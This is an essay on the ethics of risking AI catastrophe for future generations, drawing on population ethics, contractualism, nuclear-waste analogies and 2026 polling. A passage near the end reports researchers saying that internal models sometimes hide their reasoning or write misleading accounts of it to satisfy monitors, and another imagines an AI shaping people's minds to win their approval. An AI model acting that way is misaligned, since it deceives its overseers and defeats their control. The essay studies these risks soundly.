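A defender could try to correct for the missing objectors. Chwang considers the objection that someone might be struck by lightning before she can consent. He replies that if we judge acts by what the agent could reasonably expect, a very high expectation of consent is enough, even if the person dies first. The lightning in his case is unrelated to the act, but in the AI gamble the launch itself may kill the people whose consent the developer expects, so the developer has to lower that expectation to account for their possible deaths.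 A developer who thinks extinction is 90% likely can put the probability of being forgiven at no more than 10%.

This correction distinguishes the two launches, but it is too cautious. Refusing is certain to leave people who are glad of the choice, while the safer launch has only a 99% chance of doing so. To maximize the chance of approval, we would have to refuse even a 1% risk, although success would make each life twice as good. We could avoid this result by also counting how glad people would be, but then we would be comparing expected welfare, and approval would no longer play a part in the argument.

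### Values that the launch would shape

After a lasting catastrophe, by contrast, there are people to ask. Some of them might condemn the launch even though their lives are worth living. But the AI system might control their schools and news, and they might have no idea how people lived before it.

Two AI systems could be equally hard to remove and leave people equally poor. Suppose one ignores what people think, and half of them condemn its launch, while the other brings up every child to revere it, and everyone praises its launch. Most of us would think the second is the worse catastrophe because it controls people's minds, yet its launch gets twice as much approval.

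Chwang says that one of the most serious objections to subsequent consent is that it would permit mind control. He generally answers objections by trying to show that consent given in advance has the same defects. For example, critics say that people idealize their childhoods when they look back, and he answers that people can be just as unrealistic about the future. That is a fair reply about nostalgia, but it works less well when the act itself produces the approval. If an operation made every patient adore the surgeon, we would learn nothing about the operation from their thanks, whereas a patient who agrees beforehand does so with a mind that the surgeon hasn't yet altered.

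Some changes in people's values are harmless. Adults are often glad that their parents made them learn to read, partly because reading changed what they care about. But someone who can read can also find the arguments against compulsory schooling and come to agree with them. Approval is stronger evidence if the people who give it could have learned the facts and reached the opposite conclusion.

Pallies distinguishes two ways a father at a gymnastics competition may be biased. He may believe that his daughter's routine was the best, which could be false, and he may be gladder about her routine than about anyone else's, which isn't a mistake. Similarly, a woman in a lasting catastrophe may be glad of her own life and friends without being mistaken, even if other people would have had better lives without the launch. But if she approves of the launch because the system taught her that humanity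 was about to destroy itself, her approval rests on a claim that could be false.

Condemnation would be stronger evidence than praise. If the system raised people to revere it and they still condemned its launch, we could not attribute their judgement to their upbringing.

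## Weighing the interests of future people whoever they turn out to be

Suppose a town council cuts the mayor's salary, starting after the next election. The cut deters several strong candidates, and a woman who could not have beaten them wins. She is glad to be mayor even on the lower salary, and she would not have the job without the cut. Yet the council still seems to have made things worse for the next mayor.

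The phrase "the next mayor" can mean whoever holds the office next rather than a particular person. Several philosophers think we can talk about the people of 2150 in the same general way, and that doing so avoids the non-identity problem. If they are right, a man born into a lasting catastrophe caused by an AI system may have a complaint against its launch, even though he owes his existence to that launch and is glad to be alive.

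### Who the Risky Policy puts at risk

Kumar (2018), in *Risking Future Generations*, imagines a driver who speeds past a parent teaching a child to ride a bicycle. The car hits nobody, but Kumar thinks the driver has wronged both parent and child by exposing them to a serious risk without good reason. He thinks a community that adopts the Risky Policy wrongs later people in the same way, whether or not an earthquake ever releases the radiation.

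Kumar rejects the objection that the policy didn't put those people at risk, since they would never have existed without it. Kumar argues that this misunderstands risk, because any statement about a person's risk is about people who fit some description, given what someone could reasonably know at the time. For example, a man who wants to know his chance of going bald before fifty has to look at how many men of his age, class and ethnicity go bald by then. He can't learn it from everything that makes him unique, since there is only one of him.

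Suppose doctors advise a couple to take a drug for six months before they conceive, because their child may otherwise have severe birth defects. The couple ignore the advice, but their daughter is born healthy. Even if tests later show that she never carried the dangerous mutation, Kumar thinks her parents put her at risk and were lucky. Given the evidence they had, "their child" was in danger. In the same sense, "people who will live in the further future" are in more danger under the Risky Policy than under the safe one.

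Kumar uses Scanlon's contractualism to argue that the policy also wrongs these people. Nobody could find out in advance what every affected person prefers, so contractualists consider standpoints, the reasons people in a certain kind of situation usually have. We can work out what employers owe their employees, for example, without knowing who the employees are. A person living in the further future has a strong reason to want not to die at forty. Like other ex ante contractualists, Kumar weights this reason by how likely that death is. People alive now have a weaker reason to want a slightly higher standard of living. Later people can therefore reasonably reject a principle that permits the policy, and the community wrongs whoever turns out to be in their position.

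It matters whether the policy wrongs anybody or only makes the future worse, because we usually give what we owe to other people priority over our other reasons. Kumar worries that if our duties to later generations were impersonal, a government could put its own workers' jobs ahead of limiting climate change simply because the workers are already alive. He wants duties to future people to be as strict as duties to the living. Floris (2026) disagrees, arguing that people in the distant future have rights against us, but that these are less strict than the rights of people alive today.

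### Blaming a choice without regretting it

The radiation victims might still waive their complaint, as the man who wrote to *The Times* did for his mother. Kumar accepts that they can't wholly regret a policy without which they would not exist, because regret depends on what the policy did for them in particular. But he thinks that when they decide whether to blame the community, they should consider what it could have expected the policy to do to people living in their time.

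Kumar compares the moral relationship between people to the relationship between siblings. Two sisters are sisters whatever they do or feel, but they have a good relationship only if each takes the other's interests seriously. People centuries apart also stand in a moral relationship, in his view, and a community damages it by risking later people's lives for a small gain. The victims can blame the community for this, although he admits that their blame will be less personal than usual, because the community had no attitude towards these particular people.

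It seems coherent for the mayor to be glad of the pay cut that let her win and still blame the council for underpaying whoever does the job. Martin (2024) reports in *Navigating Nonidentity* that Scanlon has said it isn't obvious to him that people in this position lack an objection, but that he has no worked-out view.

### Hare, Parfit and Reiman

Parfit describes a woman called Clare who can conceive a child now who will live to forty, or wait two months and conceive a different child who will live to eighty. He says conceiving now would be worse for her child if "her child" means whoever her child turns out to be, but not if it means the particular child she would conceive now. He thinks people who confuse the two meanings overlook the non-identity problem.

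Hare (2007), in *Voices from another world*, uses the general meaning, which philosophers call the *de dicto* reading, to solve the problem. They call the reading about a particular individual *de re*. On Hare's account, a launch that ends in a lasting catastrophe can be worse *de dicto* for future people without being worse for any one of them. But Hare doesn't claim that Clare wrongs the particular child she has. Martin identifies this as an important difference from Kumar, who thinks the individual victim can say "you wronged me".

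Parfit's wide person-affecting view compares how good each outcome is for whoever lives in it, so it doesn't depend on anyone having a complaint. He supports it with a case in which different people would live in three possible worlds, for the number of years shown.

| | Mary | Kate | Ruth | Jill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 70 | 50 | – | – | 120 |
| World 2 | – | 60 | 25 | – | 85 |
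| World 3 | – | – | 30 | 10 | 40 |

Only Kate lives in both World 1 and World 2, and she lives longer in World 2. Ruth is likewise the only person in both World 2 and World 3, and she lives longer in World 3. If we count only people who exist in both worlds being compared, each move to the next world looks like an improvement, although the total falls from 120 years to 40. A series of decisions about AI could follow this pattern if each one slightly helped people already alive and gave much worse lives to the people born next. Parfit warns that generations which keep favouring themselves in this way might together wreck the Earth.

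He also argues against explaining such cases only by what an act does to the child. Any child a woman called Sarah could have would live to forty, and most people think it is permissible for her to have one. Clare's child would have the same life as Sarah's, so if Clare acts wrongly, it must be because she could have had a different child who would have lived to eighty. Kumar can accept this. Both children have a reason to want a longer life, but it is reasonable to reject a principle only if some alternative would burden people less. Clare could follow a principle under which her child lives to eighty, whereas Sarah's only alternative is to have no child.

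The philosopher Jeffrey Reiman approaches the problem through Rawls's original position, an imaginary agreement among people who don't know their own talents, tastes or generation. One of them may owe her existence to the Risky Policy, but she can't favour it for that reason because she doesn't know who she is. She can only ask how well people in each generation would live.

It is less clear that all generations can share one contract. Rawls meant his principles to divide the benefits of cooperation fairly, and people who live centuries apart cannot cooperate in the usual way. Cormack (2019), in *Contractualism and Intergenerational Justice*, rejects a universal contract between generations, though he thinks the idea of one captures some of our basic intuitions about the future.

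### One chance in a trillion

Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF*, by Bob Fischer and an anonymous collaborator, also starts from contractualism but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that contractualists should generally prefer charities like the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which provides mosquito nets, to efforts to prevent human extinction.

Like Curran's case for curing Arthur, the argument relies on comparing claims one at a time, so one person's large risk can outweigh the small risks of many others.

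Someone who may be born in the distant future has an even weaker claim to help than a living person who faces a small risk, because her claim has to be discounted by her chance of ever existing. Rethink Priorities estimates that a man produces two trillion sperm in his lifetime and a woman has about 350,000 eggs, so even a known couple could have some 700 quadrillion different children. Any particular one of them is so unlikely to exist that her discounted claim is almost zero.

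A decision about when to launch superintelligence shows how much depends on this step. Suppose an early launch is worth 5 points of welfare to Ada, who is alive now and might die during a delay, while waiting for more safety research is worth 20 points to a person living in 2150. Assume for the moment that there will be people in 2150, and that any particular possible person has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being one of them.

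| Whose claim | Size of the benefit | Chance of existing | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada, for launching early | 5 | Certain | 5 |
| One particular possible person, for waiting | 20 | 1 in a trillion | 20 trillionths |
| Whoever lives in 2150, for waiting | 20 | Certain | 20 |

The launch should go ahead if claims belong to particular possible people, because Ada's claim is then easily the strongest, but it should wait if we consider the standpoint of whoever lives in 2150, because Ada's claim is then the weaker one. The number of people alive in 2150 doesn't affect either result, because contractualists don't add their claims together.

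Discounting people's interests by their chance of existing has consequences that are hard to accept. Each radiation victim loses about forty years of life, but a one-in-a-trillion chance of that loss is an expected loss of only about a thousandth of a second. Almost any convenience for people alive now would then justify the Risky Policy, and someone who hid a bomb timed to explode in 2150 would need almost no justification. Rethink Priorities is discussing charity, and one could reply that contractualists should treat causing harm differently from failing to prevent it, but the argument relies mostly on the difference in expected welfare, which is the same in both cases.

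The essay also allows that reducing a high enough risk of extinction from AI could take priority over malaria nets if the danger came soon enough to threaten people now alive. Those people's claims would be strong because the people certainly exist. So even someone who gives almost no weight to future people's claims may have a contractualist objection to the frontier AI gamble.

Rethink Priorities considers the *de dicto* reading and rejects it for contractualists. Part of contractualism's appeal is that it explains why we care about morality: we want to be able to justify ourselves to others. Rethink Priorities argues that most people don't care about justifying themselves to people in the far future. This objection is weak because many people also rarely think about justifying themselves to strangers in distant countries, the people the malaria charity helps. Kumar's comparison with siblings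 also suggests an answer, since he thinks the moral relationship exists whether or not anyone cares about it.

### Whether people can borrow reasons from a description

Martin has a more serious objection. A health service must choose between two treatments for a painful disease. Treatment A works better but costs more, and treatment B leaves more money for other patients. The treatments suit people with different medical characteristics, so no one could benefit from both. If we consider only "the future patient", B seems worse than A for that person. But a man who can benefit only from B has every reason to want it, and it would be strange to tell him that choosing B wronged him because it was worse for patients in general.

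The case changes if we can't tell which treatment would suit him. For all we know, he might benefit from either, so Martin thinks we can properly consider the standpoint of a patient who could receive A or B, because it reflects our ignorance about a real person. In the usual non-identity cases, no one person could exist under both policies. If we used such a standpoint there, we would be giving the victims a reason that none of them has on their own behalf, which contractualists aren't supposed to do. On this view, the policy may still be wrong, but only impersonally.

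Kumar could reply with Melinda Roberts's point that every possible person has a minute chance of existing under either policy, but this would make each person's claim as tiny as Rethink Priorities takes it to be. To keep the claims strong, he has to rely on the description "people who will live in the further future", and Martin's objection applies to that description.

### Benefits as well as complaints

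If Kumar is right that the people of 2150 can complain as occupants of a general position, a defender of the frontier AI gamble can appeal to the same position. On the earlier figures for the gamble's four outcomes, a person born after the choice can expect 72 if the gamble goes ahead and 50 if it doesn't, whoever she turns out to be. No particular person has that prospect, but no particular person was at risk from the Risky Policy either, in the sense Kumar's critics required. If a general description is enough to count the danger, it is also enough to count the benefit, so the ex ante argument that non-identity seemed to rule out is available again.

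His objection to the Risky Policy doesn't automatically extend to the gamble on superintelligence. The nuclear waste policy benefits people living soon after the choice and endangers people living much later, while superintelligence might bring enormous benefits to the same later generations it endangers. Martin argues that people don't gain reasons merely by fitting a description. If that is right, a general description of future people can support neither a complaint about the danger nor an appeal to the benefits. Critics of the gamble can't rely on the general description when they count the danger, then insist on considering particular people when a defender mentions a cure for dementia.

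They can, however, dispute which description to use. The prospect is terrible for "people living under a lasting catastrophe" and splendid for "people living after a success." Martin warns that we could easily choose standpoints to produce the answer we already wanted. Kumar offers some protection against this by saying that a description should rely on what people could know when they chose and should be morally defensible. Nobody knows at the launch whether it will succeed, so neither description is suitable.

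Planners can often foresee, however, that people born in some periods will face more danger than people born in others. Suppose that without a new AI system, lives will be worth 50 for the next four centuries. With the system, they will be worth 60 for the first three centuries. In the fourth, there is an even chance that they stay at 60 or fall to 10, so people born then can expect only 35.

If the population is steady, the launch looks like a good bet for "a future person", who can expect 53.75 on average across the four centuries. But people in the fourth century lose 15 in expectation, and nobody else gains more than 10, so a contractualist who considers them separately should oppose the launch. The planners know about this danger beforehand, and it would be hard to justify using an average that conceals it. A defender of the gamble therefore has to show that it is a good prospect for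 each period and group whose risks foreseeably differ.

### Whether the standpoint includes never existing

So far it has been safe to assume that someone will occupy the position of a person living in 2150, but extinction could leave that position empty. Kumar describes the relevant people as those who will live in the further future, and everyone who fits that description will exist. Someone who asks what is best for them may therefore overlook the chance that there will be no such people.

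Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, asks how good a prospect is for someone if it includes a chance that she will never exist. Suppose you have a frozen embryo that would develop into a girl called Jill, with a happy life worth 10. You can incubate it or flip a coin to decide whether to incubate it. If never existing counts as 0, the coin flip is worth only 5 to Jill, and even a certain life worth 6 would be better for her. Thomas's intuition is that the flip is just as good for Jill as definite incubation, and better than a certain life worth 6. This fits a view he calls conditionalism, on which a prospect is as good for a person as it would be on the condition that she exists.

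Another of Thomas's cases strongly suggests that at least some such prospects can be compared. A woman in very early pregnancy can take a vitamin that will give her child a very happy life instead of a mediocre one, but it also lowers the chance that the child will be born from 95.01% to 95%. Thomas thinks it obvious that she should take the vitamin if she is choosing only for the child's sake.

For the frontier AI gamble, the choice between these views matters more than almost any estimate of how good life with superintelligence would be. The table varies only the risk of extinction. Success stays three and a half times as likely as lasting catastrophe, as in the original figures, and refusing the gamble is worth 50 in every row.

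| Risk of extinction | Value if never existing counts as 0 | Value on the condition that the person exists |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72 | 80 |
| 37.5% | 50 | 80 |
| 90% | 8 | 80 |

If never existing counts as 0, the gamble stops being worthwhile once the risk of extinction reaches 37.5%. On the conditional view, which gives the same figures as Voorhoeve's measure, the risk makes no difference, so a developer could justify raising it from 1% to 50% if that made life one point better for whoever survived. On a stricter view, a prospect that guarantees existence can't be compared with one that doesn't, so no one can say whether the gamble is better or worse than refusing it.

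Contractualists who, like Martin, agree with Finneron-Burns that existence is not one of a person's interests have some reason to leave out the chance of never existing. If extinction came forty years after the launch, Kumar could object on behalf of anyone born in the meantime, just as he does for the radiation victims. If it came on the day of the launch, no one would be born later, so only those already alive, including babies in the womb, would have a complaint.

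Reiman's approach faces the same choice. In Rawls's version of the original position, the people choosing know that they exist, and Thomas explains that this favours a high average over a large total. They would prefer a world with one person at welfare level 100 to one with a hundred people at level 99, since each of them would be slightly better off. By the same reasoning, they would choose one generation with excellent lives followed by extinction over a hundred generations with lives almost as good.

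Gregory Kavka suggested getting round this by imagining someone choosing on behalf of a client who may never exist. If never existing counts as 0, the hundred generations are now worth almost a hundred times as much as the single one, and avoiding extinction becomes overwhelmingly important. But this version favours larger totals in general, so it can lead to the Repugnant Conclusion. We can't use the meeting to work out how bad extinction is, because we already decide that when we tell the people there whether they might never exist.

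### Boonin's objection

David Boonin thinks a solution to the non-identity problem must be modest, meaning it should be no harder to believe than the conclusion it helps us avoid. Kumar recognises that his view resembles Hare's and that critics may think it fails this test.

The *de dicto* reading gives strange results in some ordinary cases. A couple with a sick son could make "their child" healthier by giving him up and adopting a healthy boy, but nobody would say they had done their child any good. A defender of the *de dicto* reading could apply it only where no particular child exists yet. That would avoid the problem, but the restriction needs some justification beyond giving the right answers.

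Kumar replies that he is applying the way contractualists already think about risk to future people, not inventing something to escape the non-identity problem. This is only partly true. Contractualists consider employees in general because they don't know each employee's reasons, and Martin points out that they should correct the general description if it doesn't fit somebody. With the Risky Policy, Kumar asks us to keep the general description even though we know that no victim would have been better off without the policy.

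Still, his view has to be more plausible than Boonin's, which isn't a very demanding standard. Boonin permits the Risky Policy even if it kills tens of thousands of people. Parfit reports that Boonin himself calls this result the "Even More Implausible Conclusion". It is easier to believe that contractualists may stretch the idea of a standpoint than that a community may adopt such a policy. Parfit's wide view doesn't require even that, because he can condemn the policy without saying that any victim would have been better off without it or that the community wronged them.

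## Whether the present generation can act as guardian

Even if the gamble on AI is a good one for people living in 2150, someone has to accept it on their behalf. A stranger who operates on a sick child without asking her parents does wrong, even if surgery is the right treatment, because the decision is theirs.

At present a few companies make most of the decisions about frontier AI. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside two of them. Both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell. Staff were arguing about whether to release future models, keep them for internal use, or stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, so the decision to train a model already imposes some of the risk.

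Bostrom thinks that competition and technical difficulty will largely determine when superintelligence becomes possible. Company leaders or policymakers may have more choice about how long to pause before using it. If so, they would be acting as guardians for everyone born later. We can ask whether they are deciding for those people's sake and whether there is a better alternative, as we would ask of parents who agree to dangerous surgery for their child. But their authority to decide is much less clear than that of parents.

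### Sharing the danger

People now alive have a lot to gain from an early launch, because many of them will die if it comes late. Companies also stand to make money, and employees told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety. An executive might reply that he and his children would die in an AI catastrophe along with everyone else, so he has a strong reason to be careful.

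Suppose a man with chest pains drives to hospital at a hundred miles an hour with his healthy daughter in the back seat. A crash would probably kill him too, so he has a strong reason to watch the road. But only he needs to get there quickly, so the best speed for him is higher than the best speed for her, however much he fears a crash.

The same is true of an AI launch. Everyone wants a launch on any given date to be as safe as possible, but the best date for the woman of 2150 could be decades later than the best date for us. Bostrom thinks that, other things being equal, living people who are poor, miserable, old or sick should want an earlier launch than those who are comfortable and secure. By this reasoning, a rich and healthy executive should be more cautious than the average person, though the money and fame he would gain by being first could change that.

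A conflict of interest doesn't always disqualify a guardian. A mother deciding whether her son should have a long course of treatment may also be wondering how she can take six months off work. We still let her decide, partly because she loves him and partly because doctors and courts can intervene if she chooses badly. No one can intervene on behalf of the people of 2150 if the present generation chooses badly for them.

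The conflict between present and future people may also be smaller than it looks. In *Duties to Future Generations, Proxy Consent, Intra- and Intergenerational Equity*, Shrader-Frechette (2000) argues that people debating nuclear waste often set the two groups' welfare at odds unnecessarily, partly because they overlook practices that would ease the problem. For AI, ordinary medicine might be one of those practices. Suppose we became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. Bostrom thinks it might then make sense to wait 50 years to launch it, because that wait would expose people now alive to less risk of death than a ten-year wait does today. A loyal guardian could therefore start by funding research on ageing that doesn't require the most dangerous systems.

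### Eight generations of peace

Sharing the danger gives a guardian much less reason to be careful if the catastrophe will probably come after his death. Rendall (2011), in *Non-identity, Sufficiency and Exploitation*, imagines a country that faces a powerful enemy and chooses to build nuclear weapons instead of a bigger army. Deterrence prevents several wars and, like Parfit's Risky Policy, changes who is born. After eight generations of peace, a war kills two-thirds of the population, and every later generation struggles to survive in a brutal and polluted world.

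Rendall thinks the country may not have wronged the people who were alive when the war began, since they also stood to gain from deterrence and had bad luck. Later generations inherit the ruined world without having had a chance of peace. But if their lives are worth living, the bomb was not worse for any of them.

Rendall (2007) argues against real nuclear arsenals in *Nuclear Weapons and Intergenerational Exploitation*. He grants for the sake of argument that deterrence makes war very unlikely, as its supporters say, but a small yearly risk adds up. He suggests that 1% a year is not an outlandish estimate for the Cold War, and at that rate the chance of a nuclear war passes 50% after 69 years. A leader who expects to live another 30 years would have a 26% chance of seeing the war, while the chance that it comes within 200 years is 87%. Each generation therefore has a reason to keep the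 weapons a little longer. Rendall (2021) points out in *Nuclear Deterrence* that future generations would be the largest group of victims, but harm to them is not salient to present politicians and voters.

An AI system that served people well for a century and then began to harm them would follow the same pattern. Its developers would have a strong personal reason to prevent failures in the first few decades, but would need some other motive to worry about later ones.

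The comparison has limits. People born after Rendall's war get nothing from the policy except their existence, while a superintelligence that worked could benefit people for thousands of years. Deterrence also renews the risk every year, whereas much of the danger from AI might come soon after launch. A developer who could show that any failure would probably happen early could more credibly claim to share the risk he imposes.

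### A bargain they might have accepted

Rendall argues that a generation can exploit its successors without making any of them worse off. Exploiting people means taking unfair advantage of them, which is possible even when they benefit. He borrows an example from the philosopher Alan Wertheimer, in which a doctor overcharges for an operation that saves a patient's life. The patient would agree to the price and gains more from the operation than the doctor does, but the doctor has still exploited him.

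A defender of the AI gamble could imagine a similar bargain, in which future people accept the danger as a condition of being born. Those with lives worth living might well agree, as Kavka's slave child might have. Rendall answers that we are not entitled to demand anything in return for causing people to exist. If you delay a woman for five minutes in a supermarket and she therefore conceives a different child that evening, the child owes you nothing.

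Rendall applies this to a chemical company, Acme, that can make a profit only by dumping dangerous waste. Two people meet at its plant and have a son, who gets cancer from the pollution. Acme can truthfully say that the son would not have existed without the plant. Rendall compares the company to a trustee who leaves an inheritance to one heir instead of another in return for a share of the money. The chosen heir is glad of the arrangement, but the trustee has contributed only the choice of heir.

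Rendall thinks future people should not be able to waive their right to a fair share, just as tenants can't waive their right to a habitable home. Suppose a thousand people want to rent ten apartments, and landlords may ask them to give up that right. The ten who move in may be delighted, because stricter rules would have given the apartments to someone else. But the landlords get more than they should and tenants as a class get less, so we don't let tenants waive the right.

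Rendall recognises that, unlike the people who fail to get an apartment, who are real and have lost something, the people who would have been born under another policy never exist. He replies with a case in which scalpers buy up the tickets for a baseball game and resell them at a high price. The buyers are happy to pay, since they would otherwise have no seats. Rendall thinks we can object to scalping on behalf of the buyers as well as the fans who missed out, because the scalpers have taken part of the gain that should go to buyers, whoever they are.

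This is plausible, but it means that the injustice is to buyers in general and not to any particular buyer. Rendall accepts this and calls such acts impersonally unjust. His view is therefore closer to Parfit's than to Kumar's, and someone living under a lasting catastrophe could not use it to claim that the launch wronged them in particular.

It is also hard to say how much the present generation may take for itself. Suppose an early launch would raise the welfare of each person now alive by 22 points and lower that of each person born later by 5. One could argue that we would be taking far more than our share, because there may be very many later people. One could also argue that people who are going to die have a claim to be rescued first if everyone born later will have a good life anyway. Rendall says that the right division depends on a wider theory of justice, so the charge of exploitation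 can't settle the matter without one.

The guardian standard is easier to apply to commercial gains. If a company launches a year early to beat a competitor, future people bear some extra risk, and the company can't justify its profit by a need like a dying person's. It could say that the early launch also saves lives, but then the justification would be the lives saved rather than the profit.

Rendall thinks we have a more urgent duty to leave future people enough for a decent life, and that when we are unsure what will happen, we should maximise the expected proportion of people who have enough. In the earlier gamble with four outcomes, refusing gave everyone a life worth 50, while going ahead carried a 20% chance of lives worth only 10. If a decent life starts at 40, his rule counts heavily against the gamble. But it gives no weight to the good lives that extinction would prevent, since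 an empty world has nobody below the threshold. He also concludes that we must avoid even the smallest risk of permanent disaster, which may be impossible if refusing also carries such a risk, from war or an engineered disease.

### If rivals would launch anyway

A guardian should not accept a serious risk if a safer option is available. Delaying AI development looks safer for people born in 2150, but many people think it isn't a real option, because if one developer stopped, a less careful one would continue.

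Suppose a careful company would launch with a 20% risk of catastrophe and its rival with a 30% risk. If the rival is certain to launch unless the careful company launches first, future people are safer if the careful company does so. If there is only an even chance that the rival would launch, the careful company can reduce the risk to 15% by not launching. Considering only the risk, the careful company should launch first if the chance that its rival would otherwise launch is above two-thirds (0.2 ÷ 0.3).

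So the company has to be fairly confident about what its rival would do, and it has to be right that it is safer. Every company in a race may believe it is the careful one, and they can't all be right. The race may also make the safer company less careful. If it has to skip so much testing that its own risk rises to 30%, winning no longer benefits future people.

Even when the argument works, it excuses only one company. Two surgeons might each insist on operating on a child immediately because, each says, the other is worse and will otherwise do it. One may be telling the truth, but if the child would do better to wait, her parents should refuse both. Similarly, the gamble doesn't become good for future people just because each company would carry on without the other. A government that could stop both companies can't use their rivalry as an excuse.

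By late 2026, some of the people developing AI were asking for restraint. Mills reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, publicly praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that leaders of companies developing frontier models were calling for a slowdown to give regulation time to keep pace. President Trump resisted because he was concerned that China would gain an advantage.

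The argument from competition with a rival is stronger for countries than for companies, because no world government can stop both sides. But parents should look for a safer treatment before they agree to a dangerous one for their child. Similarly, a government that cites a foreign rival should have tried to reach an agreement with that rival, which may be citing the government for the same reason.

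Rendall faces this problem with nuclear weapons. He expects that states under severe threat will build them regardless of the consequences for their descendants. He also thinks that nuclear states can't reliably commit not to rearm during a conflict, so a failed attempt at disarmament could make a catastrophic war more likely. But he doesn't think this justifies the huge arsenals of Russia and the United States. By the reasoning of deterrence's supporters, about 200 warheads each should be at least as stable. Similarly, a developer that really can't stop might be able to keep up with its rivals at a lower risk. If it doesn't try, it needs a separate excuse.

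### Proxy consent for nuclear waste

Delay has been easier to arrange for nuclear waste, since no country gains much by burying its waste first. In the early 1990s, the United States planned to bury its most dangerous waste permanently under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Shrader-Frechette (1993), in *Burying Uncertainty*, proposed keeping it retrievable in monitored storage for about a century while research on burial continued. Canada, Japan and six European countries had postponed permanent disposal.

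In her book, she also considers whether present people could consent to the repository on behalf of future people. Its supporters might say that we act as proxies for our descendants through representative democracy, giving what she calls second-party consent. She thinks such consent would require at least that a majority of people across time would support the policy, that a majority of present people do support it, and that it spreads its burdens fairly evenly.

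In her view, Yucca Mountain failed on every count. The two or three generations that benefited from nuclear power were a small minority of the people the waste might affect. About 80% of Nevadans opposed the repository. Most of the danger would fall on people who got little or nothing from the electricity.

She then applies four conditions for informed consent that are familiar from medicine. Experts must disclose what they know and where they are uncertain, and the person who consents must understand it, be free from pressure and be competent to decide. She thinks competence is not enough if the other conditions fail, and she gives reasons to think that they did:

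- **Disclosure and understanding.** Nobody could say how the repository would behave over 10,000 years. At Maxey Flats, a site in Kentucky for less dangerous waste, officials had said that plutonium would take 24,000 years to move half an inch. It moved two miles in less than ten.
- **Voluntariness.** To receive millions of dollars a year in compensation, Nevada would have had to give up its right to veto the site. The nuclear industry was also planning a $9 million advertising campaign to change people's minds.

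Some of her requirements are too strict. She says that future people can't meet the condition of voluntariness because they have no control over us, but babies have no control over their parents either, and parents can still consent for them. It should be enough that the proxies are free to refuse. Informed consent is also sometimes possible under great uncertainty. Patients can consent to a drug whose effects are largely unknown, as long as their doctors are honest about that. The idea of a majority across time is another problem, because nobody can count its votes, and anyone who claimed to speak for it could overrule living voters on almost anything.

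But Shrader-Frechette is surely right that if the supposed proxies reject a risk, nobody can say they have accepted it for someone else. In her view, this holds even if we predict that future people will approve, or offer them compensation that most present people would turn down. A clear refusal by the living is therefore enough to defeat a claim of proxy consent, while their agreement would still leave open whether they were entitled to give it.

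### What the public and the employees think

The best recent evidence on American opinion comes from a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, which surveyed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said AI in the United States was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% said it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly less than half said the same about competing with China, according to Ortutay and Sanders.

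Given these numbers, a company can't plausibly say that the American public has accepted the gamble for its descendants, but the poll doesn't show that the public has refused it either. The question was about speed, and didn't require anyone to weigh a 10% chance of extinction against a cure for ageing. Some people may have said "too quickly" out of worry about their jobs, since about as many wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under control. Respondents also answered two months before Mills reported what employees were saying about the unreleased models, so many lacked information that an informed proxy would want. The poll also left out people outside the United States, who would be most of those killed in a catastrophe.

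The result is still surprising if an early launch is in the interest of people now alive. Perhaps many of them don't expect to benefit, or they care more about safety or later generations than Bostrom's simplest models assume. Whatever the reason, the public may be a less biased guardian than the argument from self-interest suggests, and is probably less biased than a company with a product to sell.

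The employees who spoke to Mills know much more about the systems. Researchers said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning entirely, or write a misleading account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. This is useful evidence about the size of the risk and about whether anyone outside the companies can understand what they would be consenting to. But nobody chose the employees to speak for the public, let alone for future people, and they disagree about whether the problem can be fixed, with some wanting training to stop.

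The fear that executives will put profits first doesn't prove that they have. OpenAI says it has adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic says it may slow down or hold back even when this is costly, and that it delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security. These commitments may be sincere, but we don't usually let a guardian with a financial interest in an operation be the only judge of whether he has put the patient first.

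### Whether a vote would be enough

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that a powerful and unrepresentative minority should not impose its values on the study of risks that affect everyone. They criticise researchers, including Bostrom, more than companies. They think much of the field relies on an uncommon picture of a good future, in which technology transforms human beings and enormous numbers of people live happily across space. They cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of an association that promotes such transformations, 90% of whom were men. They would like researchers to use surveys and organised public deliberation to find out what other people want.

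They accept that an unpopular view may be correct, but they worry that relying on a single unusual view is dangerous when facts and values are both so uncertain. This worry applies even more strongly to someone about to build superintelligence. How good "success" would be depends partly on whether people want to live for centuries among machines far more capable than they are, and the people who work on such machines may be unusually keen on the idea.

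Democratic control would also give living people a say in a risk to their own lives, and voters can remove a government more easily than they can remove the head of a company. But it might not work well in practice, since 39% of Americans trust neither main party to handle AI well, according to Labow. And one country's voters have no more authority over the rest of the world than a company does.

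A deeper problem is that people born in 2150 cannot vote on the decision now. Legislatures often bind future people, and we don't think every old law is illegitimate, but later generations can usually repeal a law they dislike. Shrader-Frechette quotes Thomas Paine, who condemned "the vanity and presumption of governing beyond the grave". An AI launch that nobody could reverse would be a clear case of this, even if a large majority had voted for it. A moratorium would not be one if later voters could lift it, though a ban enforced by a world authority that nobody could remove might be just as bad.

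People who plan nuclear repositories face the same problem. In *Ethics should be tangible*, an interview published by Nagra, the Swiss organisation responsible for disposing of nuclear waste, a member of a government advisory board says it is not enough to ask everyone here whether they agree, because the project also affects future generations. *A Future Design Approach to Nuclear Waste Repository Siting* puts the number of generations affected at about 5,000 and finds that decisions in Finland, Sweden and France rely almost entirely on the present generation's perspectives. It suggests asking people to deliberate as if they belonged to an imaginary future generation, and recommends careful trials to test whether this makes a difference. Schwarz (2022) proposes bodies such as a "council of the young generation" as a bridge to people not yet born.

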